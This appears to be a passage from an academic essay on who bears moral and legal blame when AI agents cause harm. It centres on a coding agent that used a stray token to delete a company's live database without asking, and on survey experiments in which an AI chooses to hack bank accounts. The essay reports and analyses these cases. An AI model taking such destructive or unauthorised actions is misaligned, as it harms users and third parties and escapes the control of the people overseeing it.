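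Some AI agents now hire people, so more people are involved in what the agents do. Krook describes a website called RentAHuman, where an agent advertised for someone to meet its user outside a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. That errand was harmless, but an agent could also split a crime into errands so that none of the people hired knew what their errand was for.

*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that responsibility gaps come from how organisations structure delegation, and that humans remain responsible. If so, a company can prevent many of these gaps by deciding in advance who approves an agent's permissions and who checks its work. But assigning these roles may not be enough. *Find the Gap* points out that people inside these organisations rarely have roles in which they must answer to those the system might harm. For example, the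 rental firms with customers at their desks dealt with PocketOS, not with whoever decided how Cursor should handle access tokens.

The problem of many hands also weakens the dilemma about blame. Each person may have taken reasonable care with their own part while nobody checked how the parts worked together. Blame may then belong to the company for not assigning anyone to do that. But this gap would exist even if the AI system had no agency, so it doesn't support premise 4.

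### Whether responsibility is a fixed sum

Premise 4 sounds plausible partly because people talk of sharing or shifting responsibility, as if there were a set amount of it. *When to fill responsibility gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility attributed under standard models and the amount we would like to attribute somewhere. Readers could easily assume a fixed total from this definition, though it doesn't require one.

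The philosopher Michael Zimmerman rejected the assumption that responsibility is divided among wrongdoers. Kiener quotes him as saying that it "is not to be cut up, like a pie". Someone can be fully responsible without being solely responsible, because the presence of another wrongdoer is neither an excuse nor a justification. If it were, a murderer could halve his guilt by bringing an accomplice who also fired a fatal shot, and each member of a large enough gang would be barely guilty.

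Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula for blame has no fixed total either. In the earlier example, a program that deleted a volume without asking had a degree of blameworthiness of 0.531. Suppose its developer had expected a 0.60 chance that the program would destroy this customer's live data, and could have cut that to 0.05 by adding a confirmation step. If the cost of the extra step reduces blame by a tenth, as the cost of asking did for the program, the developer's degree of blameworthiness is

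(0.60 − 0.05) × 0.9 = 0.495.

The program's figure of 0.531 and the developer's figure of 0.495 add up to 1.026, and neither was used to calculate the other. If we decided that the program wasn't a moral agent and removed its figure, the developer's figure would stay the same.

The developer would be less to blame if it had tested the program thoroughly and had good reason to expect it to ask first. This is probably the best case for saying that a system's abilities reduce its maker's blame, but the blame falls because the developer has evidence that the program is reliable. A manufacturer that has thoroughly tested a smoke alarm has the same excuse if the alarm fails, even though the alarm is not a moral agent.

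Cases like the crash in the fog, where neither cause was enough alone, are harder. Carol and Dan might each be less responsible than someone who caused a crash single-handed. Kiener says this depends on the theory of causation. If causing something means transferring energy to it, each contributed less than a sole cause would have. If it means making a difference, each made all the difference, since the crash wouldn't have happened without both of them. In both theories, Carol's responsibility depends on her own contribution. That contribution would have been the same if a patch of ice, which isn't an agent, had made the car skid instead of Dan's tyres.

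Compensation does have a fixed total. If the rental firms lost $100,000 and one company pays them $60,000, the other companies owe at most $40,000. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* observes that traditional liability law looks for one or a few actors to bear the whole liability. If a court assigned 30% to a program that owns nothing and let the companies pay only the rest, Premise 4 would be true of compensation, but the rental firms would be $30,000 short.

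### Soldiers, employees and children

People are often responsible for what others do under their direction. A soldier who shoots a prisoner is a moral agent and deserves blame for the killing. The commander who ordered it is also guilty, and a commander who should have known about such killings but did nothing is guilty of failing to stop them. The soldier's guilt doesn't lessen the commander's, and they may be guilty of different wrongs. Kasirzadeh and McGeer similarly write that designing an AI system, or handing control to it, isn't the same as being directly responsible for its choices. That is true, but a developer can be entirely to blame for a careless design.

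The comparison with soldiers fails in two ways. Soldiers can recognise an unlawful order and refuse it for moral reasons, but no one has shown that current AI systems can do this. Commanders also did not raise their soldiers, whereas developers produce their systems' dispositions. Sparrow thought child soldiers were a closer parallel to autonomous weapons, because children can act for themselves without being fully responsible.

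A coding agent resembles an employee in that someone else sets the task and it chooses the steps. If an employee harms a customer while doing the job, the employer often has to pay, and the employee may still be to blame. But unlike a program, an employee agrees to the work, can resign and can lose wages. PocketOS was in roughly the employer's position, but the developers have no real counterpart. As Krook points out, ordinary relationships between a principal and an agent don't include a third party who has set the limits of what the agent can do. A developer is a little like a school that trained the employee and keeps the power to retrain them. A developer's mistakes also spread further, because a flaw in a model affects every customer who uses it, while a flaw in one employee's judgment affects one workplace.

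The best support for premise 4 is the comparison with parents. Parents shape their children, yet we don't usually blame them for crimes their children commit at 40, and we think the grown children are responsible. This suggests that responsibility passes from a maker to what they made. But as children become moral agents, their parents also lose control of them, and this loss of control seems to explain most of the change in the parents' responsibility. If parents deliberately raised a son to be an assassin, they would still be to blame for his murders when he was 40, however responsible he was himself.

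A trained system is most like a young child, since it can act but probably can't deserve blame. Kasirzadeh and McGeer note that society keeps such agents out of positions where their independent choices could do serious harm. Yet developers have far more control than parents. They choose the training data and what to reward, can run thousands of tests before release, and can withdraw the product. Parents also aim to make their children independent, while a company that sells a coding agent usually keeps control of the agent's updates. The comparison suggests that developers have more responsibility than parents do.

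### Free, deliberate and informed acts

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended a principle under which one person's act can relieve another of responsibility. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) explains that the principle applies when a second person intervenes in a way that is "free, deliberate, and informed", means to exploit the situation the first person created, and isn't acting together with the first person. The House of Lords relied on it in *Kennedy (No 2)*, where a man had supplied a drug to an adult who then injected himself and died. The Lords held that the supplier hadn't caused the death because the injection was the user's own decision. If an AI system's act could count as such an intervention, premise 4 would be true at least sometimes.

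The principle doesn't fit all the cases. *Novus Actus and Beyond* calls it strange to treat a drug addict who craves the next dose as a model of free action. If a suspect uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer fires at the suspect but kills the hostage, the suspect remains responsible for the death, even though the officer acts freely and may be negligent. In *Wallace*, a woman threw acid over her former partner, who was left in constant pain and later chose lawful euthanasia in Belgium. The trial judge ruled that there was no case for murder. The Court of Appeal disagreed and told the judge to ask the jury whether his suicide had been reasonably foreseeable. The jury convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm with intent, but not of murder. So foreseeability can matter as much as whether the later act was free.

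Thin agency wouldn't be enough to trigger the principle. A causal model could help a system act deliberately and be informed, but the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who built on Hart and Honoré's work, also required the second person to be of responsible age and sound mind. These conditions pick out people who can take over responsibility for what happens next. An AI system would have to be a moral agent in the full sense of premise 3, and nobody has shown that any current system is one. An article on AIhub warns that calling a system's independence moral agency is itself a way to deflect responsibility.

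Even if Cursor were a moral agent, the principle wouldn't apply to the PocketOS deletion. If Cursor mistook the volume for a staging volume, it wasn't informed. It was also trying to complete the user's task, not to exploit the situation for its own purposes. A firm that sent out an untrained human contractor would still be responsible if the contractor made the same mistake. The principle would fit better if a system knew the data was live and destroyed it for an aim nobody had given it. Even then, a developer is responsible for preventing such behaviour, just as a night guard is responsible for keeping burglars out.

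Human users can meet the conditions much more easily. If a customer deliberately used a coding agent to wipe a rival's server, the customer's free choice might relieve the developer of some responsibility, though less if the developer had ignored an obvious risk of misuse. If an AI agent hired someone to deliver a parcel, and that person didn't know it contained stolen goods, the delivery wouldn't relieve anyone of responsibility because the person wasn't informed. *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation* (2025) discusses a view on which an omission can't relieve another agent of causal responsibility. If that view is right, Railway's failure to delay the deletion wouldn't relieve the companies whose product sent the command.

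### What a developer could find out

A system's causal model might even increase its developers' responsibility. Matthias's argument relies on neural networks being black boxes, meaning that we can't inspect the information stored in them or, more importantly, tell what is missing. But Richens and colleagues have shown that a questioner can recover a world model from a capable agent's choices, and other researchers have read and edited parts of such models inside networks. If developers can find out what a system's model predicts its actions will do, they can foresee some of the system's mistakes and ought to prevent those that are easy to prevent.

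For example, suppose a developer tests a coding agent in simulated companies where a token from an unrelated file reaches live data 30% of the time. The developer infers from the agent's choices between tasks that the agent puts the chance at 2%, and finds that it deletes a volume without asking whenever it thinks the risk is below 5%. If customers' agents use such tokens to delete volumes 1,000 times a year, and the simulations are realistic, the developer should expect about 300 losses of live data. The developer can't say which customers will be affected, but it knows what the mistake is, the circumstances that lead to it and how to fix it, so releasing the agent unchanged would be hard to excuse.

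This argument works only if the developer recovers what the system believes, including its mistaken beliefs. The main 2025 theorem is about recovering the true environment, so the argument needs the variant about recovering an agent's own model. The system must also use that model when it acts. If its commands come from habits that bypass the model, the developer could know exactly what the system expects and still fail to predict what it will do.

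The developer must also know the system's goals, because an agent that expects an action to destroy live data may still take it if its only goal is to clear an error. The agent must also behave the same way in tests as it does in use. An update or new instructions could make the test results outdated, and a system that keeps learning from its users would bring back Matthias's original problem.

The number of tests required is another limit. A small environment with 1,000 states and 50 actions has up to 1,000 × 50 × 1,000 = 50 million transition probabilities. Estimating each one with 500 test goals would take 25 billion tests, and real computer systems have far more states. The method also works badly for rare outcomes. A developer couldn't map everything a coding agent expects, but could focus on the few commands that destroy data, send money or change permissions. So the argument is most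 convincing for severe harms that follow fairly often from a recognisable type of action.

If these conditions hold, the evidence that would best establish premise 1 also counts against premise 4. A developer that can show its system has a detailed causal model must have some way to examine that model, so it can no longer say the system was a black box. But a system might have a causal model that nobody can recover in practice. Its developer would then have less foresight, but would still have chosen to release a system it didn't understand.

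The duty should cover what a developer could have found out at reasonable cost. If it covered only what the developer knew, companies would be better off not looking, like the doctor who didn't read the warnings about a drug. A developer that ran the right tests and fixed the problems it found would have a good defence if something else went wrong. Some dangers are foreseeable without such tests. Since the PocketOS deletion, any developer of coding agents can foresee that an agent might find a stray token and use it.

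## How people divide blame between AI systems, users and developers

People may blame developers less because an AI system has agency, even if that agency gives the developers no good excuse. Psychologists study this with vignettes, short written stories about something going wrong, and ask participants to rate how much blame everyone involved deserves. These experiments show how people assign blame, not how they should. But the people who answer such surveys also sit on juries, and their habits of blame may partly explain why premise 4 sounds plausible.

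### The bank-hacking experiments

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave participants in the UK and US a scenario in which Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", without suggesting a crime. The AI considers various options, decides to hack hundreds of bank accounts, and causes losses of millions of dollars. Participants rated Brown and the AI from 0 to 100 on how far each caused the loss, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen it. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without Brown and without the AI. The ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total, so a participant could give both 100.

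The first 50 participants rated the AI at 80.4 for cause and Brown at 42.2. They also rated the AI higher for blame (78.4 against 45) and foresight (67.9 against 38.1). When participants explained their answers, they most often mentioned intention or foresight (26% of responses), then autonomy (20%) and norm-breaking (18%).

In the next experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions. When Brown told the AI to get the money by hacking the bank, participants rated him higher than the AI for cause (82 against 62.2) and blamed him far more (87 against 47), although the AI still carried out the hack. When he made only the harmless request, participants again rated the AI higher on both measures. In the remaining version, Brown made no request but told the AI that he hoped to fund a political campaign, and the AI concluded that money would increase its own influence. Participants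 blamed this AI no more than the AI in the harmless-request version, which had chosen only the means (73 against 74). They still gave Brown a blame rating of 49, which seems high given that he had only talked about his plans.

Participants also rated the AI's foresight at 52 when Brown ordered the hack and at 69 when the AI chose it. The hack was the same in both stories, and neither included information about how well the AI could predict the results. Participants seem to have inferred more foresight because the AI made the choice. The four-premise argument goes the other way, from an ability to predict to a capacity for choice.

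Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles for another 160 participants. When the AI asked Brown to generate money and he decided to hack the bank, the average blame ratings were 94 for Brown and 26 for the AI. In the original story, where the AI made this decision, the ratings were 74 for the AI and 50 for Brown. When one ordered the other to hack the bank, Brown's rating was 87 whether he gave the order or followed it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free than a person to depart from instructions.

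A further experiment added the AI's developer. In one version, Brown made his harmless request and the developer had not done adequate security tests. The developer got the most blame (82), followed by the AI (68) and Brown (36). Compared with the earlier story without a developer, Brown's cause rating fell from 50.9 to 38.1 and his blame rating from 49.7 to 36.4. The AI's ratings fell by only about five or six points, which could easily be chance. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding another human affects only how people judge the other humans.

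That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because a direct test found no significant difference between the fall in Brown's ratings and the fall in the AI's. The new story also differed in that Brown left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. This should have increased his blame, so the developer's presence may have reduced it by more than the measured fall in his ratings.

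In the other version, Brown ordered the hack, and the developer had released the AI after finding in tests that it could suggest ways to attack banks. Participants rated Brown's blame at 88, almost the same as without a developer, and the developer's at 78. In this case at least, they didn't divide a fixed amount of blame between the two.

The last experiment divided the AI into a language model, which interpreted Brown's request and planned the steps, and a tool that carried them out. Anthropic's model and Anysphere's Cursor divide the work roughly this way. After the harmless request, participants rated the tool's blame at 79, the language model's at 70 and Brown's at 28. The language model got less blame than the tool, although any causal model of the hack's consequences would most likely be in the language model. Brown also got over 20 points less blame than when the story described the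 AI as a single system, although he had made the same request.

The table gives the average ratings, with cause before blame.

| Story | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hack | 82 / 87 | 62 / 47 | |
| Brown asks for money, AI chooses the hack | 51 / 50 | 80 / 74 | |
| AI chooses the goal and the hack | 48 / 49 | 78 / 73 | |
| AI orders the hack, Brown carries it out | 84 / 87 | 56 / 57 | |
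| AI asks for money, Brown chooses the hack | 93 / 94 | 27 / 26 | |
| Brown orders the hack, developer ignored test results | 86 / 88 | 54 / 49 | 78 / 78 |
| AI chooses the hack, developer tested too little | 38 / 36 | 73 / 68 | 82 / 82 |
| Brown orders the hack, AI in two parts | 89 / 93 | model 52 / 48, tool 57 / 50 | |
| AI in two parts chooses the hack | 25 / 28 | model 69 / 70, tool 78 / 79 | |

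### What the AI knows

The bank stories varied what the AI chose but didn't specify what it knew. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) varied knowledge. Its 513 American participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. In half the stories people fell seriously ill, and in the other half heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody was harmed.

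Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution affected blame far more than whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. Participants blamed all three more if they knew. They thought the action equally wrong whoever did it, but generally blamed the robot somewhat less than the other two. When the robot knew about the pollution, they blamed it less if people fell ill than if nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people look for a human who can take responsibility, so they play down the robot's part.

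Participants were as willing to agree that the robot "knew" as they were to agree that it merely had information. Stuart and Kneer take this as a sign that people mean such words literally. This is weak evidence, though, because participants had just read in those stories that the robot knew.

Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* came closer to varying a system's causal model in a companion experiment with 347 people. In every version, Jarvis was a robot working for a farming company and was aware of a 20% chance that the fertilizer would pollute the groundwater. The simplest robot had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but none for pollution or human health. A more sophisticated one had those concepts, could hold a conversation, and formed and tested hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most sophisticated also had something like emotions.

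Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, and adding emotions made no further difference. So people may not care much about the feelings that some philosophers consider essential for moral agency. The experiment can't show which of the other abilities mattered, because the robot gained them all at once.

Participants also thought the company was less reckless and acted less wrongly when it used the more sophisticated robots. They blamed it less too, but the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055, where the usual standard is below 0.05). Kneer and Stuart conclude that people shift blame from the company to a sophisticated robot. A simpler possible explanation is that participants blamed the company less because it had been more careful, since putting a robot with no concept of human health in charge of fertilizer is a worse decision than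 using a better robot. The robot's blame would then rise and the company's fall without either causing the other.

### Giving the AI a mind

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports that people usually credit AI systems with a moderate ability to think and plan but little ability to feel. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested whether seeing more of a mind in an AI leads people to blame it more and blame the humans involved less. In the first of three studies, 180 participants read stories based on real incidents, such as a photo service labelling Black people as gorillas. They divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, they gave the AI 8%, the programmer 40% and the company 35%. Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it more responsibility and the company less.

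In another study, Joo asked 101 participants about an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. Joo told some of them that the AI was called Tony, had "situational awareness", could make intentional decisions, and was a fun-loving guy who played the guitar. The AI's share of responsibility was 10.2% with this description and 5.8% without it, while the company's share was 23.2% and 29.5% respectively.

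This is the most direct evidence that describing an AI as aware can help a company, but it is weak. Joo used a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in only one direction, and got a p-value of 0.045. A two-tailed test would give about 0.09. Joo had predicted that someone other than the AI would benefit but not who, although the first study had suggested it would be the company. We also can't tell how much of the effect came from describing the AI as aware and how much from the guitar.

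The bigger problem is that the shares had to add up to 100%. Suppose a participant thinks a company and a programmer each deserve 60 points of blame, on a scale with no fixed total, and the AI deserves none. Converted to shares, that is 50% each. If the participant then decides the AI deserves 30 points, the shares become 40%, 40% and 20%. The company's share falls even though the participant's opinion of the company hasn't changed. A study that uses shares therefore builds premise 4 into its measurements.

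Joo's remaining study avoided this by having 163 participants rate each party separately from 1 to 7. Giving the AI a name, a dog and a favourite film raised its average rating from 2.4 to 3.0. The company's rating also rose, from 5.6 to 6.0, though that increase could have been due to chance.

### Taking the AI off the list

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) let people blame an AI and then took that option away. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 199 Americans acting as mock jurors each considered two of four stories and divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI. In one story, which resembled the PocketOS case, an AI deleted important business data without checking with anyone. The victim, who managed the shared server, had ignored two emails recommending backups.

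About 36% of the participants gave the AI some fault in at least one story. One participant put 65% of the fault for the file deletion on the AI and excused the company because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35% but added that the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

The researchers then told all participants that an AI isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 cases where someone had blamed the AI, at least part of the AI's share went to the user or the victim. This suggests that people in those cases weren't blaming the AI simply as a stand-in for the company, because they would then have moved its whole share to the company.

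Much of this was probably rescaling. Suppose someone first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the AI is removed and the other proportions stay the same, the remaining shares rise to about 12%, 47% and 41%. After adjusting for this, Nguyen and colleagues still found that blame had shifted from the company to the user or victim in 26 of 95 cases. A company may therefore escape some blame even when people are not allowed to blame its AI.

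### Why the results conflict

Some studies find that people blame machines more than humans, and others find the opposite. In the bank experiments, the AI that chose to hack the bank got more blame than the user who had asked it for money (74 against 50), but less than a human who made the same choice (94). The result depends on whether researchers compare the AI with someone else in the story or with a human in its place.

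How people divide blame also depends on what went wrong. In the runaway-trolley experiments that Stuart and Kneer review, participants tended to blame humans more for diverting the trolley towards one person and robots more for failing to divert it. The results of driving studies conflict. Nguyen and colleagues cite one in which people blamed the automated driver less when both it and a human driver made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more in all the situations tested.

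Researchers also measure perceptions of AI minds in different ways. Joo asked participants how much of a mind the AI in the story had, and found a clear link with blame. Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems participants used in daily life, and found a link so weak that it may not exist. Someone could easily think their own chatbot has no mind and still accept a story about an AI that makes decisions.

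### Whether talk of reasoning protects companies

People blame an AI more when a story says that it knew about a danger or chose a harmful method. It is much less clear that they then blame the company less. The evidence that they do comes mainly from Joo, who had participants divide a fixed total of blame between the parties, and from Kneer and Stuart, who found a drop in blame for the company that wasn't quite statistically significant. When Joo let participants rate each party freely, they didn't blame the company any less.

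In the bank experiments, the developer got about as much blame when the AI chose the hack (82) as when Brown ordered it (78). These scores aren't directly comparable, because the developer had done too little testing in one story and had ignored its test results in the other. The user seems to benefit more than the developer when the AI chooses the method. Brown's blame fell from 87 to 50, though in that story he also hadn't asked for a crime.

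A better experiment would keep the request and the developer's conduct the same and vary only what the AI predicted. One group could read that a coding agent predicted a 60% chance of destroying live data, another that it predicted a 2% chance, and a third that it made no prediction. Participants would rate the blame of the agent, the user and the developer on separate scales. Some should also read that the developer could have discovered the prediction by testing, since that might cancel any reduction in the developer's blame. None of the experiments described here did this.

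### What vignettes can't show

In a vignette, participants are told facts that people argue about after a real accident. The bank story says that the AI "took the initiative" and "ultimately decided, autonomously" to hack the accounts, whereas nobody knows whether Cursor weighed any options before it deleted PocketOS's data. We can therefore use vignettes to learn how people react once they accept that an AI made a decision, but not what would persuade them that it had.

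It is also unclear what participants mean by blame. In most of the bank stories, their cause and blame ratings were within a few points of each other, so many participants may have used both scales to give one overall verdict. The two ratings differed most when the AI was following Brown's orders, where participants gave it 62 for cause and 47 for blame. A rating of 74 for blame doesn't show that people think an AI deserves to suffer or owes anyone an apology.

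The participants were mostly online volunteers in Britain and the United States who answered alone, with nothing at stake, whereas jurors hear competing accounts and have to persuade one another. Joo collected the data in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so people who now use AI agents at work may judge them differently.

Real victims may also react differently from people reading a story. Crane directed his anger at the companies, perhaps because only they could get his data back or change their products.

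## How courts and statutes assign harm done by AI systems

If PocketOS sued over its deleted database, the case would mostly concern the conduct of Railway, Anysphere, Anthropic and PocketOS itself. The judge wouldn't need to decide whether Cursor is an agent, because courts decide who pays for an accident by examining what people and companies did. They did this for harm by dogs, horses and machines long before software existed. Lawyers might still argue about what the model inside Cursor represented when it sent the command, but mainly because the answer could help show what one of the companies did wrong.

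A court would probably look first at the contracts. PocketOS was a customer of both Railway and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, and software companies' terms usually limit what a customer can recover. The general law of negligence and defective products matters more for parties such as the rental firms, which presumably had no contract with Anysphere.

### Negligence

California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill", as the California Legislature noted in its analysis of a 2025 AI bill. California law could easily apply because Anysphere and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. PocketOS would have to show that a company owed it a duty of care, that the company was careless, and that the carelessness caused a kind of loss that courts compensate.

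A well-known test for carelessness comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a barge owner should take a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that having a coding agent ask an engineer before it deletes anything costs $5 in working time, lowers the chance of destroying live data by one percentage point, and that such a loss costs $30,000. The precaution is then worth 0.01 × $30,000 = $300, which is sixty times what it costs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gave almost no blame for skipping the question at this level of risk, because it has no term for how bad the outcome is. Hand's test does.

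The probability in Hand's test is also the one a reasonable company would have used, not the one the software assigned. Even if Cursor assigned a probability of 100% to the volume being a staging volume, that wouldn't protect Anysphere. The system's internal model matters as evidence of what a company could have found out. Test results showing that an agent routinely treats stray access tokens as harmless would help PocketOS a great deal by showing that the danger was discoverable and perhaps cheap to fix. But PocketOS could also win without them, for example by proving that competing products asked for confirmation before running destructive commands and Cursor didn't.

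Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. That proof depends on an accepted standard of care, so it is harder while the industry's norms are still forming.

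A negligence claim by PocketOS might also fail because American courts often reject such claims for purely financial losses, particularly between businesses that could have dealt with the risk in a contract. Even if the claim succeeded, a jury could assign part of the fault to PocketOS for leaving a powerful token in a file. If the loss was $100,000 and the jury put 20% of the fault on PocketOS, 30% on Railway and 50% on Anysphere, PocketOS could recover $80,000. In California it could generally collect all of that from Anysphere, which could then pursue Railway for $30,000. The percentages have to add up to 100, which is the kind of fixed total premise 4 depends on, but Cursor gets no percentage because it isn't a legal person.

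### Defective products

Under American product liability law, a design is typically defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. As alternatives, PocketOS could point to a version of Cursor that can't use tokens from outside the current project, or a version of Railway's interface that holds deletions for 48 hours, as Railway's dashboard already did.

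It's less clear that courts would treat either one as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to go ahead, but courts elsewhere have often treated software as a service. The kind of loss is also a problem, because product liability covers injuries and damage to other property but generally not a business's purely financial losses. PocketOS would have to argue that its database was property and that losing it for a weekend counts as damage.

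Evidence about the network's internals might make less difference here than one would expect. If a probe showed that the model represented the volume as production and sent the command anyway, the design would have lacked a safeguard to stop the agent from acting on what it had represented. If the probe showed that the model represented the volume as staging, the design would have lacked a check on what the volume held. The same company would pay in both cases, though the experts would discuss different repairs.

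### Employers and borrowed workers

An employer has to pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes in the course of the job, even if the employer took every care. To apply this rule to Cursor, someone would have to show that it counts as an employee, did something wrongful, and did so within the scope of its work. The last condition is probably the easiest to show. Courts hold employers liable when employees do a permitted job in a forbidden way, so the fact that Cursor broke safety rules wouldn't excuse its employer.

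The first condition is the hardest to meet. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will* (2026) explains that lawyers use "agent" for someone in a relationship of trust who acts on another's behalf, which isn't what engineers mean by the word. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that judges often follow, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog, suggests that English courts might instead treat an AI system like a human agent or employee of the organisation that deploys it, and that the case for treating people and machines differently is weakening.

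Even if a court accepted the comparison, PocketOS would probably recover nothing. It set the task, so it looks like the employer, and the rule would make it pay the rental firms. Its best reply might be the English case *Mersey Docks v. Coggins & Griffith* (1946). A harbour authority had hired out a crane with its driver, who carelessly injured a man. The firm that hired them could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane, and the House of Lords held the harbour authority liable. PocketOS could argue that it likewise told Cursor what to do, while Anysphere and Anthropic had shaped how Cursor did it.

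The system's internal model would matter more under this rule than under the others, because a court would have to decide whether the "employee" itself had done wrong. The court might then ask what Cursor had reason to suspect about the volume. But proof that the software was at fault would make its employer liable, contrary to the prediction in Premise 4.

Agency law could also help Railway. PocketOS had meant the token only for managing web domains, but it worked for everything in the account. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, writes that a consumer's liability for an AI agent may depend partly on whether the consumer set it up in a way that gave it apparent authority that third parties could rely on. Railway could argue that a delete command with a valid token looked like PocketOS's own command, whether a person or an AI agent sent it. PocketOS could reply that it never knew how much the token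 allowed. The two companies disagree about how clear Railway had made this.

### Intervening causes

A defendant can escape liability for its own carelessness if some later event is the legal cause of the harm. Hart and Honoré's principle about free, deliberate and informed acts is one account of when this happens, but courts often ask the more practical question of whether the risk of that event is what made the defendant's conduct careless. If so, the event doesn't excuse the defendant, even if it is somebody else's crime.

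In *Home Office v. Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders were working on an island under the supervision of three officers. One night, allegedly while the officers were in bed, seven of the young men left, boarded a yacht and damaged another one. The House of Lords held that the government could owe the second yacht's owner a duty of care, since people trying to get off an island were likely to take a boat. As the officers' employer, the government could have to pay even though the young men were moral agents who acted deliberately and nobody thought them innocent.

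In the database case, Anysphere would have to show that Cursor's command was an independent event and that it fell outside the risks a careful maker of coding agents guards against. Philosophers argue about the first point, but Anysphere would probably lose on the second, because unwanted commands are a main reason for putting safeguards on a coding agent. A defendant could use evidence about the internal model to argue that the event was freakish, for example if the model had represented the data as live and destroyed it for some purpose that had not shown up in earlier tests. The defendant would then have to explain why its tests had not revealed that purpose.

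### Blaming the software

Defendants have already tried a version of premise 4 in court. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

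British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* on 14 February 2024. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

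Rivers reached this result without learning how the chatbot worked, because Air Canada provided no information about it. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada barely argued the point, so it doesn't settle the question. It is also easier to hold a company responsible for a chatbot that misstates a policy than for a program that takes actions. But if a company is responsible for what its software tells customers, it's hard to see why it shouldn't also be responsible for what the software does to them.

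California has since put a similar answer into a statute. Assembly Bill 316 became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". According to the law firm Baker Botts, the rule took effect on 1 January 2026 and is "narrow but targeted".

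AB 316 is narrow because it removes one defence and creates no new liability. A plaintiff still has to prove negligence or some other wrong, and the section expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation and foreseeability. Anysphere couldn't tell a Californian jury that Cursor deleted the database by itself, but it could still argue that nobody could reasonably have expected a coding agent to search an unrelated file for a token. AB 316 therefore rules out premise 4 as a defence but still allows Matthias's argument, which depends on what makers can foresee and not on whether the machine is responsible. Either side could use tests of the system's internal model as evidence about foreseeability.

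AB 316 also doesn't settle how developers should share the cost when their systems act together. Srinivasan (2026) suggests several rules. Each developer could be liable for the whole loss, or for a share in proportion to its fault, or courts could presume that the developer of the agent directing the others is mainly responsible. Cursor raises a mild version of this problem because it uses one company's model inside another company's product.

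At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that he would resist "anthropomorphizing" AI agents and the idea that they have "wills and desires of their own". According to Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (2026), he compared agents to hammers and said that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences". He added that in many cases where companies announced that a system had broken loose, the audit trails showed that somebody had instructed it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) had similarly complained in August that talk of models "going rogue" is convenient for the companies that build them.

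The comparison to a hammer works when a person orders a hack and the agent carries it out. It fits PocketOS less well, because a hammer's user decides what it hits, and nobody told Cursor to delete anything. Ferguson's remarks leave it unclear who is responsible when an agent carries out a harmless instruction in a harmful way. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, points out that the person giving the instruction often works for the company using the agent, not for the developer.

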